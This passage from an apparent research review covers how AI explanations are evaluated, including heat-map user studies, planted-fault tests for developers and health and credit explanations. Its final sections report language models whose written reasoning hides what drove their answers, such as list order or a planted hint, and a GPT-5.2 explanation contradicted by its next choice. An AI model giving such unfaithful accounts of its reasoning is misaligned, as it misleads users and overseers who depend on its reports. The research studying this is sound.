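Since few of the scores have a pass mark, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several and comparing each with the score of a random explanation. The comparison helps because a deletion score of 34 means little until one knows that random rankings average, say, 60. They also warn that if a method optimises a score while producing the explanation, a good result on that score is no longer independent evidence. Their review didn't test which of the 41 groups agree with each other.

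### Why faithfulness scores rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many scores meant to measure the same property measure different things, so they can disagree even when none is inaccurate. They rewrote eight faithfulness scores in a common form and found that the scores differ in which altered inputs they use, which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

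These differences arise because an explanation has no fixed meaning. If a program highlights two words in a review, one reader may conclude that the model's answer depends on them, which is what comprehensiveness tests. Another may conclude that those two words alone would have been enough to produce that answer, which is what sufficiency tests. Either conclusion can be true while the other is false. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues similarly report in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers don't agree on what heat maps are for.

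Shanklin and colleagues show how the choice could affect a loan applicant. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Past late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

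The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A letter with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. However, correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the figure for credit use was wrong because of a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

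Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case, but it can fail when one bad factor is enough for the 4 points to apply. If both factors are bad, changing only one has no effect, so both would appear irrelevant.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on the explanation's purpose. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the whole disagreement, because some scores also fail at their own purpose. Scores based on removing parts of an image, for example, fail when the damaged image confuses the model. Researchers also can't tell from a formula what people will conclude from a heat map, so they have to compare the scores with how well people do.

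### Early comparisons with people

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) recommended ranking explanation methods by how accurately people perform with them and checking whether an automatic score gives the same ranking. Two studies had already tried something similar with images.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. Some also saw a heat map or three similar training images with the same label. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's last layers to locate important areas, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. As a control, other people saw heat maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching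 object without using the classifier.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, people's accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the three kinds of heat map, so they did about as well with a map that contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images lowered accuracy significantly. The classifier mislabeled about two thirds of the images in the pool, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups judging dogs.

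Nguyen and colleagues then calculated the heat maps' pointing game, IoU and localisation scores, and found that all three correlated poorly with people's accuracy. This is good evidence against using overlap with an object to measure usefulness. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because people could often recognise the animal themselves and judge the label without learning anything about the classifier. The comparison did not include deletion or the other removal scores.

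Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 1,150 people and three image tasks. People studied images together with the model's output and a heat map. They then predicted the output for new images without heat maps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, another classified leaves, and the third classified everyday images, half of which it got wrong. For each explanation method, Colin and colleagues calculated

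utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

and averaged it over three sessions. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. With Grad-CAM on the wolves, accuracy in the three sessions was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without explanations, which gives a utility of 1.34.

| Task | Utility of the six methods | Utility of a heat map unrelated to the model |
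|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Everyday images | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

The unrelated maps are a valuable control because any coloured map might help people merely by making them look harder. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, reports that people predicted the model worse with unrelated maps than with none for the wolves and the everyday images, but not for the leaves.

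None of the faithfulness scores tested by Colin and colleagues could predict which methods would be useful. Measures of how complicated a heat map looks did better at predicting when explanations would fail. Baer and colleagues report that the more faithful explanations went with worse predictions in some of the tasks.

Each task compared only six methods, so finding no link is limited evidence that none exists. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests would probably have missed a moderately strong relationship. A method's utility also depended heavily on the task. Grad-CAM had the highest utility of the six on the wolves and the lowest on the everyday images.

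*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods (LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation) on 166 people, each of whom saw only one. It evaluated the maps with questionnaires, tests of what people could do with them, and mathematical scores. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation. Three methods are too few to measure how closely any score follows understanding.

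### Why comparing whole methods can't settle the question

Two explanation methods rarely differ only in faithfulness. One may produce a map with a few smooth patches of colour, and the other a map with thousands of scattered dots. If people understand the model better with the smooth map, this could be because it is more faithful or because it is easier to read.

Suppose the scattered map is more faithful, which raises people's accuracy by 8 points, but also harder to read, which lowers it by 8 points. A researcher comparing the two methods would find no difference and might conclude that faithfulness doesn't matter. If the more faithful map were also the tidier one, the researcher would overestimate the benefit of faithfulness.

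Colin and colleagues' results fit this account, since their measures of complexity predicted failures better than faithfulness did. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in a pilot study, where people found the maps from three well-known methods too noisy to use. They dropped those methods, so their main experiment tested only the more readable ones.

Baer and colleagues note that the methods in these studies also often had similar faithfulness scores. Even if faithfulness helps, the effect of a small difference may be too small to detect. A better experiment would keep the explanation's appearance the same and change only its correctness, by a large and known amount.

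### Changing correctness and nothing else

Baer and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 people, using the curves and heat maps described earlier. Each curve had 200 points, and the decisive peak or valley was in a 30-point stretch at a random position. The rest of the curve was a random walk with peaks and valleys of similar height, so people could hardly find the right stretch without the heat map.

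Baer and colleagues made heat maps less correct by shifting them sideways. Each person saw heat maps at only one of four levels of correctness (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%). At the 85% level, 85% of the highlighted stretch covered the decisive part of the curve and the other 15% covered the part next to it. Colours, smoothness and added noise were the same for everyone. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

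| Correctness of the heat map | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Participants' accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with heat maps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% correctness (9.0 to 24.0). Baer and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random and kept the heat maps' appearance constant, so this is strong evidence that correctness can affect understanding, which the image studies couldn't show.

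The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether small errors do harm. This matters because Baer and colleagues think differences of about this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

Accuracy fell only 1.9 points further between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which would be two extra errors in 20 trials. They interpreted the results as suggesting a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop helping.

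The results could also fit a simpler reading, that people's accuracy declines steadily as correctness falls. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% correctness and by another 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had almost no room left to fall. Telling a threshold from a steady decline would require an easier task, in which people still did fairly well at 70%.

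Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. Even with fully correct heat maps, more than half the people predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs, and many of them stayed near chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heat maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how the AI decided, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

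### Stating the rule and feeling that one understands

Only 37 of the 200 people could state the AI's rule, which relied on local peaks and valleys. Another 126 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 37 found no pattern or described only the heat map. Some people seem to have considered only the colours, since 23 mentioned the highlighted areas but no feature of the curve itself.

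People who saw 85% correct heat maps stated the rule about as often as those who saw fully correct ones (17 and 14 people), but they were less able to use it. Only 8 of the 17 also predicted at least 16 outputs, compared with 12 of the 14. This may be because a person who knows to look for a peak can still misread the curve when the heat map points slightly to one side. Baer and colleagues also caution that the answers they graded were short, so a brief mention of "peaks" may have counted as correct without showing much understanding.

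Participants rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heat maps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Within the fully correct group, ratings correlated with accuracy only for people who predicted at least 80% of the outputs, although this split leaves few people in each half.

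The ratings could hardly have predicted people's scores at 70% and 55% correctness, because nearly everyone in those groups was close to guessing and most of the differences in their scores were luck. The 85% group is more informative because some people in it did well and others did badly, but most of the ratings still didn't distinguish them. Many people were also wrong about their own understanding. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness.

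### What a task without a trained model can show

Baer and colleagues wrote the rule themselves instead of training a model, so they knew exactly how correct each heat map was. With a trained network, they would have had to estimate correctness using one of the disputed scores. A weak link between that score and understanding could then have meant either that correctness doesn't affect understanding or that the score measured correctness poorly.

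For the same reason, the experiment doesn't validate deletion, comprehensiveness or any other score that people use on real networks. It shows that a large loss of true correctness can harm understanding, but not whether a given deletion score reflects true correctness, which the four-word example gives reason to doubt. Readers therefore can't use a method's deletion score of, say, 0.7 to look up its expected effect in Baer and colleagues' table.

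Real explanations also go wrong in other ways than a shifted heat map, which still marks one continuous stretch next to the right place. A real method might scatter its errors or miss the same feature every time. Real models usually follow more complicated rules, and their users often know something about the subject. A radiologist might notice that a heat map has missed the lung, but nobody could tell by looking that one on an abstract curve was misplaced. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a heat map that correctly showed what the AI relied on always showed what mattered for the task too.

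Finally, no group saw the curves without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the 70% heat maps merely failed to help or misled people by drawing their attention away from the decisive stretch. The random walk made the task hard even without a heat map, so people who saw plain curves might have done just as badly.

Given this evidence, automatic scores are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. A heat map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, or that misses a feature known to drive the output, is unlikely to help anyone understand how the model works. Among methods that pass such tests, a slightly higher faithfulness score is no reason to expect that people will understand the model better.

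### Replacing the person with a model

Some researchers try to close the gap by automating the simulation test. Sun trains two models to stand in for people and predict another model's outputs, one with explanations and one without. The score is the simulatability gain, which is how much better the stand-in with explanations predicts those outputs.

This comes closer to measuring understanding than deletion does, because an explanation has to contain information that helps predict the model's behaviour. Sun relies on earlier findings that such scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But the experiments with ratings show that judging an explanation useful is different from predicting accurately.

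*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which repeats and extends an earlier test with language models in place of people, warns that the models can succeed without using the explanations. Like a person who is good at judging film reviews, a language model could predict most of a film-review classifier's outputs from the reviews alone, leaving little room for explanations to improve its predictions.

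Following Colin and colleagues' use of unrelated heat maps, a researcher could also give the stand-in explanations that belong to other inputs. If its accuracy stays the same, the stand-in wasn't using the information in the explanations about each input. A drop in accuracy would show that the explanations contained usable information, but the researcher would still have to test people on the same items to find out whether they can use it too.

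## Does the same explanation serve developers, experts and the people affected?

Developers, expert users and the people affected by a decision use explanations for different tasks, so each group needs its own test. People who can predict a model's output may still be unable to do the task they need the explanation for.

### Developers: can they find a fault?

A researcher can test whether explanations help developers by planting faults and counting how many the developers find. In an early experiment of this kind, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists about the problems they run into at work, then built these problems into income data from the 1994 American census. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average. Data scientists commonly fill in missing values this way. The model's predicted incomes then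 spiked at age 38 only because of this change.

Eleven practitioners at a large technology company explored the data and the model with one of two tools. One plotted the effects of single features in a generalised additive model, which adds those effects up to make a prediction. The other, SHAP, used Shapley values to explain a more complicated model.

| Problem | People who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
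| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 |
| Too few errors to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The first four rows are the faults in the data, and people noticed them in only 11 of 44 cases, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet people rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One person saw the spike at 38, wasn't sure what caused it, and decided it made sense. People could probably recognise the last two problems from general experience, without the plots. Nobody worked without a tool, so the experiment can't show whether the tools helped.

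In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts whose feature names the researchers had rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated its readiness above neutral. Those who saw the altered charts also answered questions about what the charts showed as well as the others did, so people can read a chart correctly without noticing that it makes no sense.

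Anyone who looked closely could at least see the spike at 38. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied faults that a developer has no reason to look for. In its example, an engineer receives a model that is supposed to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag.

They trained image classifiers on data in which a cue gave away one of the classes. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used the cue, they took images that the model had put in other classes, added the cue, and calculated

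reliance on the cue = share of these images that the model now puts in the cue's class

They called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Then they used a similarity index to compare heat maps from the two kinds of model. The index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The results below are for hand X-rays and the hospital tag, with four ways of computing the maps.

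| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging for a developer who already suspects the tag and has tagged images to look at. In the second, the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, which could cause false alarms. With the blurred background, no method reliably exposed the fault.

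Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that the maps wouldn't alert a developer who had only untagged images. One method's score of 0.75 fits that conclusion. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers count as weak similarity, so those methods' maps did differ between the two models. But the difference may not point to the tag, and a developer with only one model has no unflawed version to compare it with.

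They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some people received a warning about possible misleading cues. The explanations were heat maps, the training images that most influenced the output, or concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a concept specified in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

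| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judge the explanations ineffective when people don't know about the cue. That seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. A developer who has doubts about a model may investigate further, which is useful even if they don't reject it.

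A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for this ability that researchers can use to compare all kinds of explanation. A good score would mean that the explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a developer would still have to notice the trace.

Once developers suspect a particular cue, they can test it directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers. Explanations therefore help developers most when they suggest a cue that developers hadn't already suspected. A good test would give developers several models with explanations, some sound and some with different faults, without hinting at what to look for. A second group would assess the models without explanations. The researcher should count false alarms as well as faults found, since someone who rejects every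 model will catch all the faulty ones.

### Clinicians: do they make better decisions?

For doctors, the most relevant test is an application-grounded one, in which they diagnose real cases with and without the explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations of a real model, and 75 of them included participants with medical training.

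| What the studies measured | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the model or the explanation | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Usefulness to the user | 27 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Reliance | 2 |

Many studies measured more than one of these outcomes. According to the review's list of what each study measured, 54 of the 82 measured understanding, performance or reliance. Another 12 measured trust or usefulness but none of those three. The remaining 16 measured only other outcomes, such as how confident people were in their decisions.

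The evidence is weaker than the figure of 54 suggests. Of the 33 studies of understanding, 17 relied only on people's own reports of how well they understood, and only two tested understanding with a questionnaire. The 23 studies of performance provide stronger evidence because they all checked people's answers against the correct ones. But only three studies measured both, so researchers can rarely tell whether doctors who decided better did so because they understood the model.

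The count for reliance is low partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as willingness to let the machine decide. Some studies used "reliance" to mean how often people changed their minds after seeing the output or the explanation, which the review classifies as persuasion. Neither definition covers whether people accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones, which is what matters for patients.

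Most of the studies were also small, with 34.5 participants on average. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. A study that divides 16 doctors into two groups can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points, if their scores vary as much as Baer and colleagues assumed for their curve experiment. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't recruit enough clinicians interview a few in depth instead.

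Such interviews can turn up problems that a rating would miss. In one study from the review, most medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the features with the most and least influence. The researchers still concluded that the explanations had not made the model itself understandable.

### People affected: do they know what the explanation leaves out?

Only three of the 82 healthcare studies looked at how people with a condition used explanations of a model's output about that condition. Patients and loan applicants usually can't experiment with the model or compare many cases, so they have to draw conclusions from one explanation. They need to understand that explanation and recognise what it leaves out.

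In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations from an imaginary home health service that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any wrong conclusion came from the participant.

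Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall, and a map showed how the prediction for one person would change with two of the features. The third was a counterfactual, for example that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30. The fourth was the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

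For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one as true or false, but not the other. These examples are for a bar chart of seven features.

| Statement | Right answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses all seven features, and glucose is the most important. | True | All seven have a bar, and the bar for glucose is the longest. |
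| Age is more important than family history of diabetes. | False | The bar for age is shorter. |
| A higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. | The explanation does not say | The bars show how much a feature matters, but not in which direction. |

The third statement is a good test because it is relevant and tempting to call true. A statement about something the chart obviously doesn't cover, such as the price of the service, would fool nobody. But many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so they may answer "true" from general knowledge without misreading the chart. A researcher could avoid this by using a feature that people have no opinion about.

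The next table gives the share of correct answers. Xuan and colleagues report the 39% for counterfactuals directly, but the other three figures in the last column are estimates calculated from their regression. Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

| Explanation | Right about what it says | Right that it does not say |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
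| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

People often concluded from the map that its two features were the most influential of the seven, though the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. They also rated the map and the bar chart the easiest explanations to understand. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident in their answer than those who recognised they couldn't tell.

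Xuan and colleagues infer that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. Their evidence for over-interpretation is strong, since most people got the second kind of question wrong with every explanation. The link with ease of understanding is less certain, because the model itself was the hardest to understand, yet people did little better with it than with the map. People who didn't understand a counterfactual may also have chosen "cannot infer", the right answer to one of the two questions, because they had no idea.

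A careful reader could even be marked wrong. The researchers counted as false the statement that lowering BMI alone to 30 would have changed the result. The counterfactual rules this out only if it gives the smallest change that would work, and someone who doubted that it did could reasonably answer "cannot infer". Researchers should therefore check that the explanation settles each question, and count people as having understood it only if they answer both kinds of question correctly.

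### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets separate duties towards the organisations that use a system and the people it affects. Under Article 13, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that organisations using it, such as banks, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, the information it can give to help explain its output.

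Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of product safety law, such as many medical devices, so a patient often couldn't use it to question an X-ray diagnosis.

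The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 follows these dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is less clear that the postponement covers it. An organisation that uses a listed system would be wise to prepare its explanations now.

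Neither article describes how to test whether an explanation is clear. A bank could start by giving applicants statements about its refusal letters and asking them to mark each one "true", "false" or "does not say".

### Choosing the participants

Whether expertise helps depends on the task. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less often misled by the rearranged charts. Among people who saw the health explanations, those with more education understood them better, but education and the other personal characteristics together accounted for only about 12% of the differences in overall scores.

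The medical results are mixed. In one study from the healthcare review, senior doctors performed better than junior ones, while another found no significant difference. In a third, adding explanations to the AI's output helped the most experienced people most, but the least experienced did worse with them. An average over all its participants would have hidden the harm to beginners.

Researchers should therefore recruit the people who will use the explanation. Laypeople can replace experts only when the task needs no special knowledge. Researchers should also report results separately for each level of experience, and record what participants know about both the subject and machine learning. In the studies covered by the healthcare review, researchers had not recorded knowledge of machine learning for most of the 116 groups of participants.

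Testing whether an explanation helps experienced people more than novices takes many more participants than testing whether it helps on average. In a hospital study where half the doctors are senior and half are junior, for example, detecting a 10-point difference between the benefits to each group takes about four times as many doctors as detecting an average benefit of 10 points. Few hospitals can recruit that many, so it is usually better to test one group properly and draw conclusions only about that group.

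## Do a language model's own explanations help others predict what it will do?

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason influenced the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and wrote in its reasoning trace that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

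Nobody could have discovered this by reading the trace. Deletion scores wouldn't reveal it either, because they need an explanation that marks parts of the input, and "the show was a big hit" doesn't mark any. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the model's original explanation would have led a reader to expect the new output.

### Planting a hint

The simplest way to do this is to plant a cue. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model's answer moves to B, the researcher checks whether its explanation mentions the hint, and calculates

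acknowledgement rate = moved answers whose explanation mentions the hint / all moved answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

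Young's own experiment used 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 12 open-weight reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The final answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

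A high acknowledgement rate proves little by itself, because a model could cite the hint every time, whether or not it mattered. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model to explain its behaviour, then gave it posts about personal disputes to which the user had added an opinion. The model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The explanations therefore gave almost no information about whether the opinion had changed the verdict. Researchers should report both rates, because the 84% alone would make the explanations look honest.

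### Why the hint test loses its signal

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests stop working as models improve, because better models ignore the hints. If a researcher runs 1,000 questions with hints, 290 answers change, and half the explanations for those answers mention the hint, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 44% to 56%. If only 20 answers change, the interval is about 28% to 72%, which is too wide to tell a fairly honest model from a fairly dishonest one. Those 20 questions would probably also be unusually hard or ambiguous.

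Mayne and colleagues don't measure this decline. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. The signal hasn't disappeared everywhere, since Young's 12 models changed their answers in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with hints.

Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model. Researchers often use only questions that the model gets wrong, so that they don't confuse being influenced by a hint with being incorrect. Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently, so too few questions qualified. Karvonen and colleagues instead pointed the hints at random options, including the correct one, and still found 150 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint test therefore still works on such a model, but less cleanly.

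Even a perfect hint test would cover only the influences that the researcher thought to plant. A model's explanations may faithfully report that a professor's opinion influenced its answer, yet omit the influence of the order of a list.

### Normalised simulatability gain

In counterfactual simulation, someone predicts the model's answer to an altered question, without any need to trick the model. In most of the recent experiments, the predictor is another language model.

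The simulatability gain is hard to compare between tasks, since a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them. Then

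normalised gain = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.30 = 1/3

The explanations reduce the number of errors in 100 predictions from 30 to 20, or by a third. A value of 1 means the explanations eliminate every error, 0 means they make no difference, and a negative value means they increase the number of errors.

When the predictor is already accurate, a small improvement produces a large normalised gain. A rise in accuracy from 95% to 96% gives a normalised gain of 20%, though it is only one more correct prediction in 100. A gain of 100% is usually impossible, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that for Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, a little under half of that.

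The choice of altered questions matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include it.

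### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the questions were yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to resign. The other seventh were moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The researchers paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, which gave 7,000 pairs. Paired profiles differed in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain. Five language models then predicted how the tested models would answer the second question in each pair.

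Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalised gains varied even more between subjects, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and some combinations of model and subject had no detectable gain. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

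An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gains, averaged over three models per family.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference (points) |
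|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and no confidence interval for the differences includes zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some information about themselves that outsiders don't.

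Explanations from an unrelated model still produced about nine tenths of the gain. This may be because capable models weigh age and chest pain in similar ways, so a reason written by one is roughly true of another. If so, a high normalised gain is weak evidence that a model has described its own workings. The difference between the last two columns of percentages is better evidence, but it is small.

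Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models on the same data about how one of them behaves, then asked both to predict the effect of new edits. The model predicting its own behavior did no better than the other. This is a reason not to rely much on an advantage of 2 to 4 points, but it doesn't contradict the table, since these were yes-or-no predictions by small models after special training.

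### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations help on average, but some do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. For the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger ones had rates mostly between 6% and 9%. Some of these explanations may not have misled the predictors, who might have been wrong without them too.

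In one clear case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

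In the income questions, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely. Changes in sex, race or age made little difference, although explanations might be expected to fail mainly on such sensitive attributes. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed complicated factors.

### A small gain for people, and a large gain in confidence

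The 18-model comparison used language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people, most of whom used language models often. GPT-4 had answered general-knowledge questions. For example, it said no when asked whether one could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The participants then predicted its answer to an altered question, such as whether one could replace the pins if the Oscars had the same size, shape and weight as the pins. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

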